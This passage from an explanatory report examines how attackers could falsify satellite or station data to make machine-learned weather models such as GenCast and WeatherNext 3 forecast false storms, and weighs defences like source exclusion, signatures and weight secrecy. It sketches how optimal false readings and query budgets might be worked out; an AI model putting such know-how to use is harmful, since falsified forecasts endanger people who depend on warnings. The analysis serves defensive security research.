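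With ordinary averaging, one participant who biased temperatures everywhere could shift the forecasts by up to 1.7°C. Coordinated participants who altered only a patch of the map created false regional anomalies of more than 3.5°C. When the server used a trimmed mean instead, the attack on the whole map raised the error by only 2 to 13%, but the patch attacks still raised it by 281 to 603%.

The likely reason is that honest participants in different regions also send different updates. A local falsification does not have to look like an outlier, so trimming may leave it in place. Weather observations present the same problem, since a real storm also affects one region and leaves the others unchanged.

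### From one satellite to the analysis

Imgrund and colleagues, Arif and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues all altered the finished grid, so nobody has shown that an attacker who controls one satellite could create the patterns that make these attacks work. This gap concerns both the size of the change and its shape.

Adding this much noise looks achievable for an attacker. Imgrund and colleagues reason that an average satellite accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. Their noise budget is only 0.25% of the background error, which is usually smaller than the observation error. To estimate the background error, they ran GenCast for one 12-hour step, compared the result with the analysis and averaged the variance over the globe. However, the error differs greatly between regions. Natural error is smaller where observations are dense, so the same added noise would be easier to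 notice over Europe than over the Southern Ocean.

A rough calculation supports their view. Cardinali, Pezzulli and Andersson (2004), in *Influence-Matrix Diagnostic of a Data Assimilation System*, estimated that the earlier forecast had 85% of the influence on ECMWF's analysis and the new observations 15%. Suppose these are the weights at one point, and one satellite has 1%. Weights are inversely proportional to error variance, so the satellite's typical error is √85, or about nine, times that of the earlier forecast (the background error). Under the reading of the noise budget that best fits the published detection rates, the analysis moves by 5% of the background error. Moving it that far means shifting the satellite's data by five times the background error, which is only about 0.54 of the satellite's own typical error. Under the other two readings, 0.25% and 7%, the shift would be 0.03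 and 0.76 of the satellite's typical error. All three shifts are well within the range that quality control accepts.

An attacker could also increase the error by repeating the false shift. In the same example, one shift of b moves the analysis by 0.01b. If the forecast carries 85% of the error in each analysis into the next and the attacker adds the same shift each round, the error grows to 0.037b after five rounds and eventually approaches 0.067b. In the real atmosphere, errors also move, grow and decay, so the attacker would have to keep adjusting the readings to follow them.

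The shape is harder to achieve. For small changes, assimilation turns a change δy in the observations into a change Kδy in the analysis, where the gain matrix K depends on B, R and H. An attacker who controls one satellite can choose only that satellite's entries of δy, and so can create only the patterns that K makes from them.

K favours broad patterns. The errors described by B extend over large distances, so the software treats a broad change in the readings as a likely error in the earlier forecast and a fine, jagged one as noise in the observations. If every observation carried the same false pattern, the share that reached the analysis would be roughly

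V_b / (V_b + V_o),

where V_b and V_o are the error variances of the earlier forecast and of the observations for patterns of that width. For a broad pattern with V_b four times as large as V_o, 80% gets through. For a fine one with V_b a hundredth of V_o, only 1% does. With one satellite against many honest sources, both figures would be much lower.

The instrument also limits what an attacker can falsify. A satellite sounder measures radiation from thick layers of air, so it cannot produce a false pattern that alternates between thin layers. It usually records wind only indirectly, through the movement of clouds and moisture, while the attack on GenCast alters wind directly at every level. Each instrument also supplies far fewer readings than the grid has values. ECMWF's 60 million daily observations, divided among 90 instruments, average about 300,000 per instrument every 12 hours, while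 each input state has more than five million values. Thinning also discards many of the readings.

An attacker with full control of the grid still cannot produce every false forecast. Deng and colleagues note that, for some cyclone tracks, there may be no permitted change to GraphCast's two input states that produces the desired forecast. An attacker who could tamper with only one satellite's observations would have even fewer false forecasts to choose from.

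The attacker also has to send the false readings before the analysis exists, and so cannot fit the perturbation to the actual input states. Imgrund and colleagues suggest fitting it to a forecast of those states made from the two preceding states, but report no experiment testing this. A perturbation that depends on fine detail might lose much of its effect if the forecast is slightly wrong.

However, the attacker can use any pattern that K can create, not just the one from the GenCast experiment, as long as it leads to the same false storm. With g again as the gradient of the wind over a city, changing the readings by δy changes that wind by about g·Kδy. For a given size, the most effective δy is proportional to Kᵀg, restricted to the satellite's own readings. Meteorologists already do this kind of calculation to estimate how much each instrument improves a forecast.

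A centre could therefore trace the gradient from GenCast back through its own assimilation system to find the most effective false readings for each satellite and predict their effect. The researchers would then feed those readings through the complete system, including quality control and bias correction, and run GenCast on the resulting analysis. If the forecast showed a storm, tampering with one satellite would be enough. If not, they could repeat the test with two satellites, then five, until a storm appeared. The number needed would probably vary with the instrument and the place, since the attacker gains most where few other sources measure the same air.

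### Forecasters that read raw observations

Some newer systems feed observations directly to a neural network, which could let an attacker who tampers with the observations alter the network's input directly. These systems differ in how much of traditional assimilation they replace.

*Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) keeps a separate assimilation step but builds it around a machine-learned forecaster. The program starts from an existing forecast for six hours earlier and adds a correction, initially zero. It runs the forecaster, uses a second network to calculate what the instruments should have measured, and adjusts the correction until the calculated measurements fit the real ones. Both networks' weights stay fixed.

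The search works much like an attack, except that it aims for agreement with the observations instead of a false storm. Because software can calculate gradients through both networks, an attacker with a copy of them could also work out how each reading affects the forecast. The state that the search finds is also specific to one forecaster. Starting a physics-based model from it might make the forecasts disagree more often without any tampering, which would make the cross-check described in the previous section less useful.

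*End-to-End Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) introduced Aardvark, which replaces the whole forecasting chain with three networks. The first turns readings from stations, balloons, ships and satellites into a gridded state, the second steps that state forward in time, and the third produces local forecasts. ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP learns to predict future observations from past ones, without using an analysis even in training.

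In such systems, an attacker who has the model's weights can optimise one satellite's readings directly, as Imgrund and colleagues warn. The attacker no longer has to find a grid pattern and hope that assimilation will reproduce it. Each instrument is still limited in what it measures, and other sources still dilute its influence. But the network learned how much to rely on each source from untampered data, so ordinary training does not teach it to limit the influence of a falsified source. Nobody appears to have published an attack on either system.

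#### WeatherNext 3

WeatherNext 3 is probably the first large operational system to take in raw satellite images. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (3 September 2026) lists Search, Gemini and Maps among the products that use it. The model bypasses assimilation only in part, because it receives two conventional analysis states six hours apart along with the 12 latest hourly images from geostationary satellites (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026).

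A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator and continuously observes a large part of the globe. Its images reach the model after about an hour, so they are at least five hours more recent than the latest analysis. This lets the system make a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours. For rain, the hourly updates gain two to three hours of lead time, mainly in the first part of the forecast.

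For those last five hours, the model has much less redundancy than an ordinary analysis. The images come from several satellites, but each covers a different region, so at most places the newest data probably depend on one or two of them. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proved a condition under which two sources are too few to identify a false one. The analysis states still keep the model close to the real weather, which should make it easier to fake a sudden rainstorm in the next few hours than a hurricane next week. The model also predicts future satellite images and uses them as input for later steps, so a false pattern could persist.

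Hourly forecasts help an attacker who has no copy of the model. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 trials would take 500 days on a system that forecasts every 12 hours. At one trial per hour, they would take six weeks, though each would require tampering with live satellite data. Hourly forecasts also help the defender, because the attacker has to keep a false storm in the forecast as new images arrive. A storm that appears and disappears between hourly forecasts would look suspicious.

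WeatherNext 3 uses temperature and humidity readings from weather stations directly only in training, as targets to predict. A false reading from an airport can still reach that day's forecast through the analysis states, although assimilation dilutes it. Tampering can also affect training. The operational version trained on data up to 30 June 2026, including reports from about 5,000 airport stations. If the readings from Charles de Gaulle were among them and nobody removed the April spikes, the model has learned from tampered data. Two brief spikes in years of hourly readings would have practically no effect, but a small bias maintained at many stations for years might affect the forecasts.

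The station forecasts could also improve quality control. Early in the forecast, their error scores for temperature are up to 30% lower than those of the previous WeatherNext model, even at stations Rasp and colleagues left out of training. If the expected gap between a reading and the forecast also shrank by 30%, the five-standard-deviation limit in the Paris example would fall from 7°C to just under 5°C, low enough to reject the second spike without using readings from neighbouring stations.

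#### Leaving out one source at a time

Networks that read observations directly might make another defence practical. The centre could run the forecast once with all its data and then again without each instrument in turn. With 90 instruments, that means 90 extra runs, each taking minutes, whereas repeating a full conventional assimilation 90 times would take too much computing for routine use. If a hurricane disappears from the forecast only when the centre leaves out one particular satellite, staff know which data to examine.

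The network would have to be trained to handle missing instruments, for instance by leaving out random ones during training. The test would also produce false alarms, because a real storm over a remote ocean may first appear in the data from only one satellite. An attacker who controlled two satellites could put the same false pattern into both, so leaving out either one would not remove the false storm. Testing every pair of 90 instruments would take about 4,000 runs.

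## Restricting data sources and access to the model

A forecasting centre that distrusts a satellite can stop using its data. It can also ask suppliers to prove where their data came from, and the developer of a model can keep the weights secret. These measures apply before anyone makes a forecast and make tampering harder. A state that falsifies data from its own satellites can still get around most of them.

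### What a forecast loses without some of its data

For safety-critical purposes such as military or space operations, Imgrund and colleagues suggest using only data sources that the forecaster trusts and has carefully checked. They expect this to make forecasts less accurate. Forecasting centres can measure the loss with a data-denial experiment, in which they rerun past forecasts without one class of observations. Centres have long used such experiments to judge whether a new satellite is worth the money, since Dance notes that one can cost billions of pounds.

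*A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026) gives ECMWF's latest results. The researchers reran the assimilation for the summer of 2022 and the following winter, leaving out one class of data each time, and started both the physics-based model and AIFS from the resulting analyses. Forecasts north of the tropics worsened most without data from conventional instruments such as weather stations, balloons and aircraft, while those south of the tropics worsened most without satellite microwave measurements.

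AIFS usually lost more accuracy than the physics-based model when data were missing. For high-altitude wind in the tropics five days ahead, its error rose by at least twice the percentage that the physics-based model's did when conventional, microwave or infrared data were missing. One likely reason is that AIFS adds less error of its own, so errors in the starting state make up more of the total. The missing data also changed the character of the analysis, and AIFS handles such changes badly. Without conventional data, the average sea-level pressure fell by up to 2 hectopascals at high latitudes. AIFS was not retrained for the reduced data, and retraining might recover some of the loss.

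The table compares the largest losses with what ECMWF gained by moving from the physics-based model to AIFS. A loss of six hours means a five-day forecast is only as good as a forecast for five days and six hours used to be.

| Change | Region | Effect on a five-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS instead of the physics-based model | North of the tropics | Gains about 12 hours |
| AIFS instead of the physics-based model | South of the tropics | Gains about 24 hours |
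| AIFS instead of the physics-based model | Tropics | Gains about 36 hours |
| AIFS without conventional data | North of the tropics | Loses about 6 hours |
| AIFS without microwave data | South of the tropics | Loses about 6 hours |

These are averages over whole regions and seasons. A single storm over a remote ocean could depend much more on one instrument.

A centre worried about tampering would exclude data by owner rather than by type of instrument. *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) lists the satellites that ECMWF's physics-based system used in summer 2022, including 17 microwave instruments, three of them on Chinese satellites. Losing those three should reduce forecast accuracy far less than losing all 17, because the other 14 measure much the same things.

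Excluding American data would remove far more satellites from the analysis than excluding European or Chinese data. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 American satellites, 14 European and three Chinese. Satellites of all kinds accounted for 78% of the observations' effect on ECMWF's short-range forecasts in 2020 and 2021. In an older simulation with an American forecasting system, removing all microwave and infrared data from US satellites increased forecast errors worldwide.

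Which data sources count as trusted depends on the forecasting centre's country. *Clearing Skies in the Forecast for the Nation's Weather Satellites*, a 2021 American paper from the Center for Space Policy and Strategy, warned that forecasting centres might come to rely on high-quality data from an adversary, meaning China. A Chinese centre could make the same argument about American data, but would lose far more by excluding it.

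### Networks that depend too heavily on one source

The loss can be much larger for a network that takes observations directly as input. McNally and colleagues trained an early version of AI-DOP, the ECMWF project behind GraphDOP, on all its sources and withheld some only when it made forecasts. *A comparison of observing system experiments* reports that withholding data did far more harm than in the physics-based system, in some cases up to about 100 times as much. Without conventional data, AI-DOP could not produce usable temperature forecasts.

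McNally and colleagues suspect that the network relies too heavily on microwave data. They add that the comparison was uneven, because AI-DOP had much less infrared data to fall back on, and that training it with missing sources might help. Such training would also be worth doing for security. If a forecast gets much worse without a source, someone who falsifies that source can probably do a lot of damage, so data-denial experiments also help show which instruments to protect first.

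Such rankings can mislead, though. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes a machine-learned assimilation and forecasting system for which gaps in the training archive were filled with simulated observations. Three types of instrument that had seemed oddly unimportant before this change seemed far too important after it, because the simulated readings lacked realistic errors. The paper concludes that an instrument's importance can't be inferred directly from a machine-learned system.

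Other networks handled missing data better. *OMG-HD* (2024) describes a regional model that lost only a little accuracy when its developers hid 5% to 50% of its weather stations. For most variables and lead times, it still beat the American physics-based model they compared it with. In tests of *DAWP* (2025), which forecasts satellite observations, leaving out any type of data raised the error, but two of the instruments were partly redundant.

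A centre may not have to give up a distrusted source completely. In another experiment with AI-DOP, McNally and colleagues added data from one microwave instrument to the training archive, and forecasts improved even in a later period when that instrument supplied no data. A centre could therefore spend months checking a source's old readings and then train on them, without accepting its live data. This would leave a small risk of poisoning but would stop an attacker from using the source's live data to steer forecasts.

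### The risk that a trusted source is compromised

Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might compromise a trusted source without anyone noticing. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 63 trusted satellites has a 0.1% chance per year of being secretly compromised, that each of three distrusted ones has a 1% chance, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one satellite is compromised is then 8.9% a year, and dropping the three distrusted ones reduces it only to 6.1%. If the distrusted satellites each have a 10% risk instead, dropping them reduces the total from 32% to 6.1%, a much larger reduction for the same loss of accuracy.

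Dropping sources also gives the remaining ones more influence, but the effect is small. In the earlier example, one satellite had 1% of the weight in the analysis and all new observations together had 15%. If the centre drops sources that held a third of that 15%, the satellite's weight rises to about 1.05%. The rise is slightly larger if we count the fact that the short earlier forecast also gets worse.

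A centre could instead keep all its sources for the main forecast and run a second assimilation with only the trusted ones. The second system would have to start from its own earlier forecasts, because starting from the main system's would let in false data. Judging by the denial experiments, it should usually be accurate enough to show the same major storms. If a hurricane appeared only in the main forecast, staff would know to examine the excluded sources, although one of those might have been the first to observe a real storm.

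Forecasters have already come close to losing a source over security. In June 2025, a US Navy centre planned to shut down the system that received data from DMSP, a series of American military weather satellites, to remove "a significant cybersecurity risk" to its supercomputers (NOAA, 2025). The Navy postponed the shutdown by a month at NASA's request. Defence officials later agreed to keep sharing the microwave data until the sensor failed or the programme ended, which was planned for September 2026, according to NASA's *SSMIS Data Collection to Continue into 2026*. Although the Navy was worried about its computers rather than false readings, the case shows how hard it is to cut off data that other people depend on.

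### What authentication can prove

To sign a message digitally, the sender's software reduces it to a short fingerprint and uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature fits the message. If someone changes a single digit in transit, the check fails. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly these data. Everyone can still read the signed data, so signing does not conflict with open data.

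An encrypted connection, such as the one that protects a banking website, secures data only between two computers. Observations usually pass through several computers, and an intruder on one of them can alter a reading and send it on over a secure connection.

| Where someone falsifies the reading | Encrypted connections | Signature by the national weather service | Signature by the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
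| At the sensor, by heating it | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| On the link from the station to the weather service | Protects | No protection | Protects |
| On a computer that relays the data to other countries | No protection | Protects | Protects |
| At the operator, with control of the signing keys | No protection | No protection | No protection |

False temperatures from the Paris thermometer could still have carried a valid digital signature, as could readings that a state falsified from its own satellite. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting those data a possible military strategy, with consequences for civilian users too.

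Even an honest satellite operator cannot protect a reading by signing it once, because software on the ground converts the raw signal into calibrated measurements, and any change to the data invalidates the original signature. Each processing centre has to check the incoming signature and sign its own output, so the forecaster has to trust every centre in the chain.

### What weather services use in 2026

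National weather services exchange observations through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency. They are still moving from an older dedicated network to a system called WIS2, which uses public networks such as the internet where possible, according to WMO's manual. In WIS2, a weather service publishes a short notification containing a web address, and subscribers download the data from there. WMO's *WIS2 Operational Newsletter (No.2)* announced a tool, due in January 2026, that shows which stations report through the old system, the new one or both.

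In a draft of the standard for these notifications, WMO described core data as fully open and wrote, "No security considerations have been made for this standard." A notification can include a checksum, which reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who can replace both the data and the notification can calculate a new one. WMO lets owners restrict who can read some data outside the core set, but this does not verify that the data are genuine. WMO does not appear to require digital signatures on observations, and the recent changes listed in its *WIS2 Operational Newsletter (No.3)* concern filters, contact roles and publication times.

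Aviation has stricter rules about who may connect. In the online discussion *How are Signatures/Provenance/Integrity handled?*, a contributor explained that aviation weather messages did not yet carry signatures. The messages travel over a closed network, which gives some assurance to users connected to it but perhaps not to anyone who receives the data later. Some aviation weather services now require every user to present a digital certificate and allow the data to be signed.

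Some protection starts at the instrument. Meteorological Technology International reports that the manufacturer Vaisala offers message authentication for the radio signals from its weather balloons. Balloons are a sensible place to begin because forecasting centres rely on them to correct biases in satellite data.

Mahendran and colleagues recommend encrypted processing of satellite data, strict access control and protection of the supercomputers. ECMWF already divides its network into separate security zones, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. These measures protect the data after they arrive, but they would not stop a reading that was falsified before it reached ECMWF. The number of weather satellites that sign their readings on board does not seem to be public.

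### Keeping the weights secret

The attack on GenCast depends on gradients, which an attacker can calculate only with the model's weights. One calculation backwards through the network shows how the wind over a city responds to each of the 11 million values in the two input states. Without the weights, the most direct method would be to change one value at a time and rerun the model, which would take 11 million runs for a single gradient.

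More efficient attacks change many values at once, but even these would usually need more than 1,000 queries. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries would take 500 days if the attacker had to tamper with live observations for each one.

This estimate understates the attacker's difficulty in one respect, because the weather changes between queries. A perturbation that works on Monday may not work on Tuesday, so the attacker would have to find one that works on many different days. So many attempts would also be conspicuous. If each had a 3% chance of setting off the ideal variance test, as the attack on GenCast did, 1,000 attempts would cause about 30 alarms, whereas the centre would expect only one without tampering, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

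In another respect, the estimate may be far too high. If a company lets customers run its model on their own starting states, an attacker can experiment on the model without touching a satellite. At one run a minute, 1,000 queries take 17 hours. Keeping the weights secret therefore achieves little unless the company also limits this access.

#### Attacking a substitute

An attacker can also train a substitute on ERA5, which is public, or download an existing model. Success then depends on how much of the attack transfers. Perturbations designed to remove rain from GenCast's forecasts had half as much effect on GraphCast's. If that holds for other targets, and the effect grows in proportion to the perturbation, the attacker has to double every change, which quadruples the noise variance. The noise needed for a false extreme of wind or temperature then rises from 0.08% to 0.32%, above the attacker's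 budget of 0.25%. Under the same assumptions as before, the ideal variance test would catch about 98% of these attacks instead of 3%.

Secrecy could be a real obstacle to an attacker, even though substitute models are easy to get. But the figure of one half comes from only one pair of models and one kind of attack, and an attacker could do better by designing the perturbation against several public models at once.

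Public models also become outdated. In May 2026 ECMWF stopped running Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in real time. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) attributes the decision to an upgrade of the physics-based system that changed the data these models start from. An outdated model is probably a poorer substitute for one that suits the current analyses, but an attacker could fine-tune it on recent analyses, as ECMWF did with AIFS.

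#### Copying a model from its forecasts

A centre that keeps its weights secret still has to publish forecasts, and an attacker can train a network to reproduce them. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow because the attacker cannot choose the inputs. But a 15-day forecast in 12-hour steps contains 30 examples of the model turning one state into the next. Two such forecasts a day provide about 22,000 examples a year, while 40 years of ERA5 contain about 29,000 steps of the same length. If the centre published every member of a 50-member ensemble in full, it would release 29,000 examples in ten days.

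Successive steps of one forecast resemble each other, so these examples contain less information than the same number from ERA5. Centres may also publish only some of the variables and heights that the model uses. More seriously for the attacker, a copy can make nearly the same forecasts as the original and still have different gradients, as the four networks trained on a simulated fluid did. Nobody appears to have tried copying a global weather model this way and using the copy for an attack. A centre could run this experiment on its own model before deciding whether secrecy is worth the trouble.

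#### What secrecy would cost

Much of what is known about these weaknesses comes from researchers who downloaded public weights. Imgrund and colleagues needed them to attack GenCast, and Selz and Craig needed them to study error growth. Gradients are also useful for ordinary science. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) calculates from them how much each observation contributes to the forecast. An attacker would want this information, but a centre would also want it when deciding which sources to protect. If only the developer has the weights, everyone else has to trust the developer's claim that the model is robust.

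Mahendran and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security. They say tools for explaining a forecast can show an attacker where the model is sensitive, and that an attacker can also manipulate the explanations. They don't recommend secrecy, since transparency is a guiding principle in weather forecasting and an attacker would usually still have to break into a system to alter the data. They also consider model theft largely irrelevant to ECMWF, which regularly publishes its models.

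As a compromise, a developer could publish older versions of the model and give the current weights only to researchers who agree to test them. But if the current version is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, it probably has most of the same weaknesses. To benefit from secrecy, the developer would have to train the operational model separately, and nobody knows how different it would need to be. Weights that are already public can't be made secret again, because copies will stay in circulation.

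### What institutions recommend

Mahendran and colleagues wrote their white paper for Destination Earth, a European Union programme that builds detailed simulations of the planet. They doubt that adversarial training is practical for weather and have more confidence in procedures that keep the data secure. They also recommend tests in which a team plays the attacker, external audits, and voluntary codes of conduct that cover cybersecurity and human oversight. The white paper does not set a minimum level of robustness or name sources that a centre should exclude.

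In a July 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, Kuglitsch, Dramsch (who works on AIFS at ECMWF) and colleagues put more emphasis on the people who run the instruments. They call for constant monitoring of weather stations, faster methods for correcting suspicious records, and protection at every stage of an AI system. They also want station operators, national services and forecasting centres to tell one another about anomalies, because none of them can protect the whole chain alone. The difficulty is that a careful check of the data can take days, but the forecast has to go out on time.

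Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires measures against attacks on high-risk AI systems, explicitly including inputs designed to make a model fail. But Mahendran and colleagues explain that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because weather warnings are the responsibility of national governments. The Act could still apply to AI systems that use forecasts, such as a safety component in an electricity grid. Following the clause is voluntary for weather services, so the white paper proposes codes of conduct.

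### Whether to delay deployment

Imgrund and colleagues go further than either group, arguing that weather services should delay large-scale use of machine-learned models unless they can fully trust the underlying data. Even an ideal statistical test missed most of their attacks, no weather model comes with a useful guarantee, and a hidden hurricane could cost many lives. They think such an attack is probably too difficult for ordinary criminals but within reach of a state.

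Forecasting centres already use machine-learned models operationally. ECMWF launched AIFS for operational use in February 2025 and its ensemble version in June 2025 (ECMWF, 2026). It upgraded both in May 2026, together with the physics-based system.

Delay would make sense if physics-based forecasts were much safer. Mahendran and colleagues believe they are, because they think finding an effective perturbation for a physics-based model would take an unfeasible amount of time and money. That seems too strong, because some centres already have adjoint models, which calculate the gradients an attacker would need, and a state could build or obtain one. Physics-based forecasts are probably harder to attack, but nobody has measured by how much.

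The condition that Imgrund and colleagues set is also nearly impossible to meet. No centre can fully trust data from dozens of satellites and thousands of stations in many countries, so a centre that waited until it could might wait forever, and its forecasts would be worse every day in the meantime. By ECMWF's figures, going back to the physics-based model would lose between 12 and 36 hours of lead time at day five, depending on the region. Giving up a whole class of observations loses about six hours at most outside the tropics. A centre worried enough to accept less accurate forecasts should therefore consider restricting its data before giving up the model.

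The chance of an attack needed to justify a delay depends on how much the attack would cost and how much better forecasts would save. If better forecasts saved €50 million a year and a successful attack cost €5 billion, a delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the annual chance of such an attack by at least one percentage point. Nobody has a good estimate of either the chance or the cost of an attack.

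The argument for waiting is more convincing when a centre wants to switch off its physics-based model or let software issue warnings without a person checking them. Either change would remove a chance to notice a false forecast before anyone acts on it. Kuglitsch and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI systems that make decisions on their own during storms.
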